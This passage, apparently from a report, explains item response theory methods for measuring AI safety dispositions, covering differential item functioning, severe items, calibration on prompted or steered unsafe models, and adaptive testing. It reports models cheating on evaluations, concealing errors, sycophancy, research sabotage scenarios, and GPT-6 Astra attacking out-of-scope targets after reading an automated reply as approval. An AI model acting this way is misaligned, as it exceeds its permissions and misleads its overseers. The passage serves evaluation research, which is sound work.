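*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used this method on translated capability tests. About 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered the same questions in several languages. The anchors for each language were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least. On average, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the general-knowledge items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Among items with significant DIF, the typical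 change was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

Discrimination was even less stable than difficulty. On the maths test, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination. The same models answered every version, so the study tests the effect of translation, not of replacing one cohort of models with another. Still, if careful translation can change an item this much, we shouldn't assume that a safety item keeps its parameters when developers change their training methods.

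Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are "specific to the evaluated model population" rather than properties of the items themselves. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the difference between cohorts that remains after anchors put them on a common scale.

Severe items are the hardest to check for DIF because so few models fail them. Suppose we compare two groups of 67 models, each with normally distributed trait levels, and know everything except the item's difficulty. With a = 1.5, the difficulty of an item in the middle of the scale has to differ by about 0.5 units between the groups to be statistically significant. For an item at b = −3, it has to differ by about 1.4 units.

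Researchers may also not know which groups to compare. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) presents a method that sorts respondents into classes by their response patterns alone. The classes could match developers or training methods, but researchers would need outside evidence to establish what the classes represent.

Invariance can also fail between people and models. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI, a Big Five questionnaire does not measure the same thing in language models as in people. Either the test is flawed or personality, if models have it, works differently in them. So even if people usually move from small lies to large ones, we can't assume that models do.

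### More of the same thing, or something different

The example treats concealing a serious error as an extreme form of flattery. But even the two mildest lapses, excessive praise and agreement with a wrong claim, may be different behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal activations during sycophantic praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement, and found a separate direction for each. Adding or subtracting one direction strengthened or weakened that behaviour without affecting the others, and the pattern was similar across model families and sizes.

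Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a similar split between three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations with social pressure. The responses looked much alike, and a classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the activations separated the modes perfectly from the 14th layer onward. This separation would be weak evidence if it were measured on the cases used to fit the boundary, because a linear boundary over thousands of activation values can separate almost any grouping of 948 cases. The finding that the modes rely on different attention circuitry is stronger evidence that they differ.

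Separate mechanisms don't rule out a common scale. People's arms and legs contain different bones, but tall people usually have both long arms and long legs. Similarly, praise and agreement could have different mechanisms inside each model and still rise and fall together across models because the same training affects both.

Researchers could test the scale more directly by taking a model that often conceals serious errors, training it not to flatter, and then measuring concealment again. On the example scale, a change from θ = −3 to θ = 3 lowers flattery from 99.9% to 18% and concealment from 50% to 0.01%. If flattery fell that far but concealment stayed near 50%, the two lapses would not belong on one scale, at least for models trained in this way.

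Items at the severe end depend on capability as well as disposition. A model can praise a report without having read it closely, but it must notice an error before it can deliberately conceal it.

### When harder items measure something else

Evaluators need hard items to separate very safe models, but making an item harder can change what it measures. This is a particular danger for quasi-traits, whose safe end may be only an absence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a multidimensional form of the 2PL in which an item can depend on several traits. With disposition θ and reading comprehension c, it becomes

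P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ + a₂c − d)))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits, and a larger d makes the item harder. Suppose an evaluator hides evidence of an accounting error deep in a long file, and the resulting item has a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 1.5 and d = 2. A model with θ = 2 and average comprehension (c = 0) reports the error 27% of the time. A less honest model with θ = 1 but much better comprehension (c = 2) reports it 82% of the time. The item ranks the two models in the wrong order on honesty because it mainly measures comprehension.

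Ambiguity is another cause of drift. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.33 for clear failures and 0.67 for passes, but 1.01 for borderline cases. If a harder scenario mainly produces borderline responses, the score depends heavily on who the raters are.

Items can also become hard because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. An assistant might find an error that a colleague of the user has confessed to in confidence. Whether it should tell the company's auditors at once depends partly on how much loyalty and privacy matter. A model that waits may simply disagree with the test's author.

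| Possible drift | Check | Result that suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Give the model the same file with no reason to conceal the error | It misses the error about as often as before |
| Ambiguity | Have several people score the same responses independently | They disagree much more than on easier items |
| Contested ethics | Ask people with different views which response is right before testing any model | No response has broad support |
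| Any other trait | Compare the item with easier items for the same disposition, across models that vary widely | It has little or no correlation with them |

The control version in the first row can change what a score means. If a model reports the error in 60% of the original scenarios and 65% of the controls, at most a small part of its failures comes from the incentive to conceal.

Evaluators can also check whether capability demands predict which items models fail. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model rate 360 reading questions on 18 such demands. Half of the questions had no answer in the text, so the correct response was to say so. A classifier using only these ratings predicted which questions a model would get right with an average AUROC of about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding ratings of how strongly each question invited overconfident answers raised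 the AUROC by only about 0.02. If capability ratings predict failures on a set of deception items that well, the set probably measures more than deception.

If evaluators remove every item that raters disagree about, they may also remove situations in which very safe models behave differently from one another. They could instead keep those items and report them separately.

### Traits with two harmful ends

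For some traits, such as risk aversion, neither end of the scale is safe. The two-sided model by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues allows for this with a lower and an upper limit. In their example of a sure $10 against two gambles, the limits are −3 and 1, with higher values meaning more risk aversion.

Without special instructions, Llama 3.2 had an estimated risk aversion of −2.79, Gemma 3 of −0.20 and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs of 1.10. With a = 1, the two-sided formula gives them chances of 63%, 94% and 49% of choosing the best option. Llama 3.2 does much worse than Gemma 3 because it is too reckless, and the DeepSeek version does much worse because it is too cautious. A single success rate can't distinguish these two problems, but items with different limits can, because reckless and overcautious models fail on different items. A refusal test can make a similar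 distinction if it includes both harmful and harmless requests, since models that are too lenient fail on the harmful ones and models that are too strict fail on the harmless ones.

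## Items written to discriminate at the extremes

Before choosing items, an evaluator can decide where a test should be precise by setting a target information function, which is the amount of information the test must supply at each trait level that matters. The evaluator then selects items from an item bank (a store of calibrated items) or writes new ones until the test meets the target. This is difficult at the extremes because the items are hard to write and there are few models to calibrate them on.

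### From a release cut-off to a set of items

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its θ is above 1. The cut-off has to come from outside the test, for example from the θ of an earlier model that behaved acceptably in use. The developer wants to classify a model half a unit from the cut-off correctly about 98% of the time. As an earlier section explained, this requires a standard error of 0.25, or information of 16, at θ = 1. The item bank holds 20 items of each of five kinds.

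| Kind of item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Information at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful request | 2.0 | −2 | 0.01 |
| Request with a cover story | 1.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Request inside a professional task | 1.2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Long task with a strong incentive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Request with an ambiguous aim | 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |

The evaluator starts with the most informative items, all 20 long tasks, which together provide 9.8 units of information. Another 18 professional tasks bring the total to 16.3, so 38 items meet the target. A random selection from the bank would need about 64. An evaluator who chose by discrimination alone would start with the blunt requests, which provide almost no information at this cut-off.

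With these 38 items, the estimate for a model at θ = 0.5 or θ = 1.5 falls on the wrong side of the cut-off about 2% of the time. If releasing a dangerous model is worse than holding back a safe one, the developer can require an estimate of at least 1.5. A model exactly at the cut-off would then pass only about 2% of the time, but a model at 1.5 would pass only half the time.

Selecting items from a larger bank requires a computer. Verstralen and Verhelst (1991), in *The Sample Strategy Of A Test Information Function In Computerized Test Design*, describe programs that find the smallest set of items whose information exceeds a stated minimum at a few trait levels. They argue that these minimums should be set at the boundaries between classes of respondent, rather than at levels typical of each class, as designers had usually done. A developer who can block a model, restrict it or release it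 fully has two such boundaries, one between blocking and restricting and one between restricting and full release.

Their argument rests on an approximation for the chance that a respondent's estimate falls on the wrong side of an edge. The larger the following ratio, the smaller that chance:

z = (area under the information curve between the respondent and the edge) / √I(θ)

I(θ) is the information at the respondent's trait level, and z is the number of standard deviations between their expected score and the score at the edge. At z = 2, the error rate is about 2%.

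In one example, a test has four items, two at b = −1 and two at b = 1, all with a = 8. At θ = 0 its information is 0.086, which implies a useless standard error of 3.4. Yet a respondent at θ = 0 passes both easy items and fails both hard ones 99.9% of the time, so the test almost always puts it in the middle class. A gap in the information curve can therefore be harmless if the test is only used to classify respondents.

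Such steep items are rare, however. To reach information of 30 at trait levels of both −1 and 1, a designer needs 4 items with a discrimination (a) of 8, 28 items with a = 3, or 153 items with a = 1.

### Moving an item's difficulty

When the bank has no items near the target, the evaluator has to write some. Changing a scenario changes its difficulty if it makes a safe response more or less likely at a given θ. In the 2PL, a change that lowers the log-odds of a safe response by β raises the difficulty by β/a.

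*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) estimates effects of this kind for 12 features of a model's environment, six of them classed as strategic. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of the paper, the strategic and non-strategic features contributed about equally to explaining behaviour across 23 models and 11 environments. Item writers who attend only to incentives may therefore change an item's difficulty unintentionally through other details. It is safer to change one feature at a time and measure the effect.

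An item is harder to pass when the unsafe act brings a larger reward or safe behavior brings a larger penalty. For example, an assistant will find it harder to report its own mistake if the report will end the project than if it has no consequences. For the unsafe end of the scale, the writer should do the reverse and give the unsafe act a large penalty and no benefit, so that only very unsafe models fail. Romero and colleagues apply this principle to cooperativeness. In their items, a mildly over-cooperative system gives up a small bonus to help a partner, whereas an extremely over-cooperative one abandons its objective even when the consequences are catastrophic.

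An explicit prohibition makes safe behaviour easier. OpenAI describes a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not say how the agents could use the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions. Vague rules also make failures harder to interpret. AISI notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. An item made harder by vague rules can therefore start to measure something other than the model's disposition.

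Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. Suppose each step of a task has a = 1.5 and b = −2, the steps are independent, and one unsafe step fails the task. The task's difficulty is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of completing every step safely.

| Steps in the task | Difficulty of the whole task |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 |
| 10 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 |

Resisting a hundred blunt temptations in a row is thus about as hard as resisting a single subtle one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same rule for multi-turn attacks, where a model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

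If a model's steps tend to fail together, difficulty rises more slowly than in the table. Judge errors also accumulate across steps, so a judge that wrongly marks 0.5% of safe steps as unsafe would fail a faultless model on 39% of the 100-step tasks. Counting unsafe steps preserves more information than a single pass or fail (1.54 compared with 1.07 for a model at the difficulty of the 100-step task).

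Evaluators can start a model partway through a task that has already gone wrong. AISI has 297 scenarios in which models act as research agents inside AI companies and could sabotage the research. In a newer version, a separate model generates the beginning of a sabotage attempt, and the model under test has to continue from there. This may make safe behaviour harder, because the model must break with what appears to be its own earlier conduct. An April 2026 AISI study found that the phrasing of the user's message also affects sycophancy.

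If a multiple-choice scenario openly describes one option as dishonest, most models will avoid it. Matching the options for how good they sound, as Okada and colleagues did with questionnaire statements, removes this clue. Romero and colleagues prompted their item generator to write options in comparable terms and to check that the correct option was not so attractive that even the more biased system would choose it.

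Item writers can also collect cases that existing models get wrong, without starting from a theory. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks this way after its standard tests became relatively saturated. The method produces hard items, but it biases comparisons with the models that supplied the failures. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 5% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If an evaluator builds a test from requests that the first model reliably fails, the first model will fail every item and the second will fail about 5%. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed set of jailbreaks, where it expected low refusal rates from GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. A fair comparison requires models whose failures were not used to select the items.

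### A battery with items for every level

A harmless example from the rubrics by Romero and colleagues illustrates severity. A system must maximise its average payoff and can either take $100 for certain or gamble. The scale measures risk aversion, from −3 (extreme recklessness) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (extreme caution). The last two columns show the chance that the system correctly takes the sure $100, under the 2PL with a = 1.5 and the level as the difficulty.

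| Level | The gamble | Average payoff of the gamble | Strongly risk-seeking system (θ = −2) | Neutral system (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% chance of $160 | $80 | 18% | 82% |
| −2 | 10% chance of $500 | $50 | 50% | 95% |
| −3 | 1% chance of $1,000 | $10 | 82% | 99% |

A system that takes the first gamble may be only mildly reckless. Taking the third gamble means giving up $90 on average for a remote chance of winning, so that item separates extremely reckless systems from the others.

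The battery, published in October 2026, applies this approach to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. For each propensity, experts wrote a rubric that describes seven levels, from −3 to +3, and gives examples of each. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to generate 8,376 items. Each item is meant to separate two adjacent levels. A system at the more biased level should choose the biased option, while a system at the less biased level should choose the option that serves the stated goal.

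For each item, the generator stored the range of levels at which the goal-serving option should win. For an item that separates −3 from −2, that range runs from −2 to +3. To check these ranges, Romero and colleagues gave each item and its rubric to a second model, GPT-5.1, without showing it the stored range. GPT-5.1 returned a usable range for all but two items. Its range matched the stored one exactly on 30.5% of them and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

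| Levels the item should separate | Stored range | Exact match | Within one level at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −2 | −2 to +3 | 59.7% | 96.0% |
| −2 and −1 | −1 to +3 | 21.0% | 82.7% |
| −1 and 0 | 0 to +3 | 7.7% | 62.5% |
| 0 and +1 | −3 to 0 | 8.8% | 71.8% |
| +1 and +2 | −3 to +1 | 33.4% | 89.8% |
| +2 and +3 | −3 to +2 | 52.5% | 96.5% |

Agreement was best on the items for the extremes. This may be a good sign for measurement in the tails, or it may reflect a general preference for wide ranges, since the rater also tended to extend the ranges that stopped at 0.

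The overall figures are weaker than they seem. The six ranges occur equally often within each propensity. A rater that could identify only which end of the scale an item concerned, and always answered "−1 to +3" or "−3 to +1", would match a third of the items exactly and come within one level on all of them, beating GPT-5.1 on both measures. GPT-5.1 apparently did tell the two ends apart, since Romero and colleagues report that it did not reverse them. Researchers could use the released annotations to test whether it also told mild items from severe ones, by checking whether its limits move steadily with the intended ones.

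Agreement also varied by propensity. The rater's range exactly matched the stored range for 62.1% of cooperativeness items but 6.2% of psychopathy items, although 77.6% of the psychopathy items were within one level. For benevolence and universalism, the two ranges differed by more than one level on average.

Romero and colleagues stress that this check covers only the labels and does not estimate any system's θ. Both models used the same rubrics, so their agreement can't show that the rubrics are right. Showing that would require evidence that real systems fail the items in the intended order.

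The labels also need adjusting before anyone uses them as difficulties. An item that separates −3 from −2 should have its even-chance point near −2.5, but its stored limit is −2, and the two-sided model by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues puts the even-chance point at the limit. If the items work as designed, entering the labels unchanged would make strongly biased systems look about half a level less biased than they are.

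Most of the banks have enough items for fine distinctions. With a = 1.5, a test needs 29 items at the boundary between two levels to put a system half a level away on the correct side with 98% confidence. Half of the banks have 420 items, or 70 for each pair of levels. The smallest bank, for conformity, has 48, or eight per pair, which would put such a system on the correct side only about 86% of the time.

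### Calibration needs models that fail

An item's intended severity is a hypothesis that calibration tests against responses. For an item at the dangerous end, the calibration cohort must include models that fail it. Suppose 192 models have normally distributed trait levels with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only five or six of them would fail an item with a = 1.5 and b = −3. Even if the evaluator knew every model's θ and the item's discrimination, the standard error of the difficulty would be 0.30, compared with 0.11 for an item at b = 0.

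Twenty models at θ = −3 would provide slightly more information about this item's difficulty than the whole cohort of 192. To estimate the discrimination as well, the evaluator should spread the twenty models out, for example from −4 to −2, because the steepness of the curve can't be estimated from a single trait level.

Statistical priors help with the inflated discrimination estimates that small cohorts produce. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept, which is −ab in the 2PL. The table shows the results of their split-half comparison, repeated from an earlier section, and what they would mean for a test that nominally meets a target of 16 with all its items at the cut-off.

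| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination retained by the top 25 items, without priors | 28% | 38% |
| Discrimination retained, with priors | 68% | 76% |
| Actual information for a target of 16, without priors | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Actual information for a target of 16, with priors | 7.4 | 9.2 |

Because information depends on a², even the test with priors would fall well short of its target. On AdvBench, the evaluator would need about twice as many items as planned. The loss is probably smaller with the full cohort, which has twice as many models as each half. Still, an evaluator who picks the items with the best estimates should add a safety margin and check those items on new models.

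A prior gives a finite difficulty to an item that no model fails, but that value comes mostly from the researcher's assumption, so it can't replace data from models that would fail the item.

### Can prompted, steered or retrained models stand in?

For some dispositions, ordinary models already fall away from the benign end. AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating in evaluations attempted to cheat. An ordinary cohort may be enough to test items on such dispositions, but evaluators have to create unsafe models to test items on rarer behaviour.

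The easiest way to get extreme responses for testing these items is to prompt a model to play an unsafe character. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards either end of four propensities. The shifts were measurable, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Romero and colleagues recommend the same procedure for their battery. However, it risks circularity if the persona prompt, the items and the labels all draw on one rubric. A model told to ignore every downside can identify the option that does so, and may therefore fail the items in the intended order simply by following the description.

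Models prompted to adopt a persona can also portray it too crudely. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas changed how models described themselves, but the models' behaviour in separate conversations did not match those descriptions. A model given an unsafe persona may fail obvious items but miss opportunities that a dangerous model would find on its own.

Steering works without an instruction to misbehave in the prompt. Researchers can also adjust the strength of the steering gradually, which helps to fill in the range between safe and dangerous models. But steering may suppress refusal directly without creating the motives or habits behind natural misbehaviour. Strong steering can also damage other abilities, so the model may fail a long task because it has lost track of what it was doing.

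Training a model to misbehave produces a tendency that persists across prompts. Such a tendency is closest to what evaluators fear, but producing it takes more work, and the training examples largely determine which items the model fails. For example, a model trained on fraud may give extreme responses to financial items but ordinary responses to everything else.

All three can stand in for naturally dangerous models only if the items have the same parameters for the stand-ins as for those models. Suppose personas have a 50% chance of passing each item in a set at θ = −1.5, while naturally dangerous models have that chance at θ = −3. An evaluator who calibrated the items on personas would estimate θ at −1.5 for a naturally dangerous model that passes half of them, making it look much safer than it is.

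Without naturally dangerous models, nobody can directly check whether item difficulties estimated on models made to misbehave also apply to naturally dangerous ones. Evaluators can check this partly by comparing item difficulties between ordinary models and those made to misbehave in the middle of the scale, where both groups sometimes fail. They can also calibrate the extreme items separately on prompted, steered and retrained models. If the three sets of difficulties agree, the result depends less on how researchers produced the misbehaviour. Calibration on personas alone supports only the narrower claim that the test can detect models that behave like those personas.

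The safest end of the scale has the same problem, because items there need respondents that sometimes pass them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed their models to be maximally cautious. Those instructions could create such respondents for refusal items, but they would probably not make the models more honest.

### A test that separated two frontier models

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes a test that recent models failed without any instruction to misbehave. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a harmful action against targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in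 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the first two percentages is 48, with 14 failures for Astra and 3 for Sol. Equally safe models would differ this much by chance less than 1% of the time. But zero failures in 48 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%, so GPT-5.5 might be no safer than Sol.

The scenario is far better matched to these models' trait levels than blunt requests are. With a discrimination parameter of a = 1.5, a run would give information of 0.47 at Astra's trait level and 0.13 at Sol's. On this scenario alone, Sol would score 1.2 units safer than Astra.

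The gap may overstate the difference in disposition, because completing the action also takes skill. OpenAI classes Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, so Sol and GPT-5.5 may have tried and failed more often. Measuring how often models take the first step outside their authorised scope, rather than how often they complete the action, would reduce the effect of skill.

Ambiguous permission also complicates the comparison. Astra often asked before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed the action, so the vague rules don't explain every failure. AISI says the main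 limitation of its results is that the environment showed signs of being simulated.

The two models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

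If every item has a positive discrimination and the same parameters for both models, no pair of trait levels under the 2PL can make Sol clearly safer on one set of items and Astra clearly safer on another. The tests may measure different dispositions, or differences in skill may affect AISI's scenario more. Training may also have made OpenAI's items easier for Astra specifically. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to explain which alignment tests it had constructed after training, which is directly relevant to this last possibility. A developer that used only one of the tests for a release decision could therefore place the same model on either side of a cut-off, depending on which test it chose.

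AISI considers earlier incidents a valuable source for tests like this one and believes its methods can be scaled up substantially. However, items based on past incidents can only cover failures that someone has already seen, and AISI describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent and open technical question.

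## Adaptive tests and items generated during testing

In an adaptive test, a program chooses each item based on the model's responses so far, so a very safe model soon gets harder items and a dangerous one gets easier items. Exams such as the GRE and the TOEFL use this method. AI researchers are interested in it mainly because full benchmarks are expensive to run. According to *Position*, running one model through all of HELM, the general benchmark collection that includes HELM Safety, takes over 4,000 GPU hours or $10,000 in API fees.

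An ordinary adaptive test chooses from a fixed item bank, so it measures poorly above the bank's hardest items. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, tried to remove this limit by having a language model write new items during the test.

### The adaptive loop

The loop that Spagliardi and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Set the estimate of θ to 0, the middle of the scale.
2. From the unused items, pick the one with the most information at the current estimate.
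3. Give the item to the model and score the response as safe or unsafe.
4. Estimate θ again from all the responses so far.
5. Stop if the stopping rule is met. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose a bank has items with a = 1.5 at every difficulty, and the evaluator uses a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that gives two safe responses and then an unsafe one would produce these estimates:

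| Item | Difficulty (b) | Response | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | safe | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.49 | safe | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.86 | unsafe | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Each new item has the difficulty of the latest estimate, because with equal discrimination that item is the most informative.

Spagliardi and colleagues stop the test after a set number of items. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, stop when the standard error falls below a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but always give at least 30 items and at most 500. Their system, ATLAS, covers four capability benchmarks and TruthfulQA. A fixed length makes the amount of testing predictable but leaves some models less precisely measured than others. A precision threshold makes precision more even across models, but the number of items each one needs is harder to predict.

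For a release decision, the test could stop once the estimate is two standard errors from the cut-off. With perfectly matched items (a = 1.5), this takes about 8 items for a model one unit from the cut-off and about 29 for a model half a unit away. The evaluator then gives most of the items to the models that are hardest to classify.

### When the bank has no harder items

The standard error falls quickly only while the bank has items near the model's trait level. The table shows how many items with a = 1.5 it takes to reach a standard error of 0.3 for a model at θ = 2, ignoring the prior.

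| Hardest items in the bank | Chance of a safe response | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 50% | 20 |
| b = 1 | 82% | 34 |
| b = 0 | 95% | 110 |

In the last row, the program needs more than five times as many items as in the first row, even though it always chooses the best available item. If the bank has only 50 items at b = 0 and the rest are much easier, the standard error stays near 0.44.

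A precision threshold can also stop the test too early. Suppose the hardest items are at b = 0 and the test stops at a standard error of 0.5, calculated with the prior. A model at θ = 5 has a 98% chance of passing 34 of these items in a row. If it does, its estimate is 2.1 with a standard error of 0.5, and the test stops. The estimate is almost six standard errors too low because the prior has pulled it towards the middle and the standard error is calculated as if that estimate were correct. An evaluator can guard against this by requiring the model to fail several items before the test can stop on precision. If the model never fails, the result should be a lower limit on θ instead of an estimate with a margin of error.

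### How many items adaptive testing saves

Spagliardi and colleagues ranked ten held-out models on short tests and compared each ranking with the one from the full benchmark. They defined agreement as the rank correlation between the two, averaged over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten models. The table shows the smallest adaptive test that reached an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement reached with the same number of random items.

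| Benchmark | Items in the bank | Adaptive items | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

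The AIR-Bench result is striking, but an agreement of 0.90 is a modest standard. If a short test ranked ten models but swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the agreement would still be 0.94. Six items can also cover at most six of the benchmark's 314 risk categories, so a model that is safe in general but gives dangerous help in one category would probably look as safe as any other.

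Adaptive selection brought no benefit on HarmBench, perhaps because the models differ so much that any small sample of items can rank them. In the Future of Life Institute's list, HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. Large differences seem a more likely explanation than the one from Spagliardi and colleagues, who suggest that the models vary little on this benchmark, which would make it easy to compress.

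On SafetyBench, the adaptive test was ahead at first, with an agreement of 0.71 after 19 items compared with 0.46 for random selection. But random selection reached 0.90 at about 556 items, and adaptive selection hadn't reached it by 3,000. Poor calibration may be one cause. With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 remained to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items, so many items must have looked highly discriminating by luck. The adaptive test may also have chosen items from too narrow a range of difficulty. At 68 items, a fixed subset drawn equally from all four quarters of the difficulty range reached 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the adaptive test.

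Spagliardi and colleagues propose predicting where adaptive testing will help by dividing the standard deviation of the items' discriminations by their mean. A high ratio means a few items provide most of the information. The rule worked for AIR-Bench (0.92) but not for SimpleSafetyTests, which had a large adaptive advantage despite having the lowest ratio (0.46). SafetyBench had a ratio of 0.93, but noise in a small calibration can also raise the ratio.

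Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured how accurately a short test recovers a model's full-benchmark score. They calibrated the items on three quarters of their models, tested the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, they recovered scores with 18% to 34% less error using ten adaptive items than using ten random ones. The rank correlations with the full benchmarks were between 0.92 and 0.94. With 25 items, adaptive selection had only 4% to 21% less error. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

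Spagliardi and colleagues saw the same convergence on AIR-Bench at about 50 items. They explain that the adaptive program soon uses up the few highly discriminating items, while a growing random sample picks up more of them by chance. Using the full benchmark score as the criterion also favours random items in longer tests, because the plain score on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the full score. An adaptive test has to estimate the full score through the item response model, and any error in that model remains however many items the test uses.

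Adaptive selection kept its advantage longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed. At 25 items, its error was 22% lower than random selection's, and random selection needed about 55 items to match it. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were about equal.

### A short test inherits the benchmark's ceiling

Both safety studies evaluate a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark's results. If the benchmark has a ceiling, a short test can do well by this standard without separating the safest models.

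Suppose ten models take a benchmark. Five are spread out over the lower part of the scale, and the other five are so safe that only chance determines their order on the benchmark. A perfect new test would rank all ten by their true trait levels. It would match the benchmark on the lower five but agree only by chance on the upper five, so its agreement would average 0.88 and it would fail the 0.90 standard. A short test made from the benchmark's own items could agree with the benchmark more closely, because it would include some of the same accidental failures.

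Score recovery has a similar weakness. An evaluator who assigned 0.975 to each of the 67 models that score above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, without testing any of them, would be wrong by at most 2.5 percentage points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a shortened test doesn't show that the original benchmark predicts safety in use, or that its items will remain informative for future models.

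A better criterion is the standard error at the benign end, for example at θ = 2 and θ = 3. Because every item adds information, no subset of a benchmark's items can have a smaller standard error than the full benchmark at any trait level. Adaptive selection can therefore shorten a test that has a ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires new items.

The standard error is accurate only if the item parameters are, so evaluators also need to check predictions against new behaviour. They could estimate θ for the top-scoring models from the short test, then predict how often each will fail on harder items not used in the estimate. If these predictions are no better than ones based on the plain safety score, the extra distinctions between top models are probably noise.

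Li and colleagues similarly split each ATLAS benchmark into random halves, ranked the models on each half and compared the two rankings. Rankings by θ agreed more closely than rankings by accuracy on all five benchmarks. The largest improvement was on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, where the correlation rose from 0.943 with accuracy to 0.981 with θ. The correlation between rankings on two different mathematics tests, GSM8K and the elementary mathematics part of MMLU, rose from 0.50 to 0.74. These comparisons include both weak and strong models, so a safety evaluator would have to repeat them on the top scorers alone.

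### GETA: writing items to order

Automatic item generation began in education with templates such as "a + b = ?", which a program fills in with numbers. Language models can now write items without a template, but *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to evaluate the quality of these items. It cites two studies in which people took tests with both human-written and model-written items, and the two sets had similar ranges of difficulty.

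Jiang and colleagues combined item generation with adaptive testing in GETA (Generative Evolving Testing of Values). They first collected 15,000 items from existing datasets, 5,000 each on social bias, ethics and toxicity. Eight models responded to these items: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral Medium, Mistral 7B, Orca 2 13B and the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

The researchers used these responses to train three neural networks. The first estimates a model's θ from its responses, with higher values again meaning safer. The second estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from the eight models' responses to it. The third, a version of Llama 3 8B, receives a difficulty and a discrimination and writes an item to match. The test then runs as follows:

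1. Each model responds to a few seed items, and the first network estimates its θ.
2. For each model, the program sets a target difficulty equal to the estimate and asks for high discrimination.
3. The generator writes 100 new items for that target.
4. All eight models respond to all the new items.
5. The second network estimates the difficulty and discrimination that each item actually has.
6. The ten items closest to the target count towards the model's result, and the program estimates its θ again.
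7. Items that miss the target by more than 0.5 go into a training set. When enough have accumulated, the generator trains on them, with each item now labelled with its estimated difficulty and discrimination.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat for ten rounds. The retraining in step 7 is meant to extend the range of difficulty. If the generator produces an item harder than any in the original data, that item becomes a training example for writing very hard items in later rounds.

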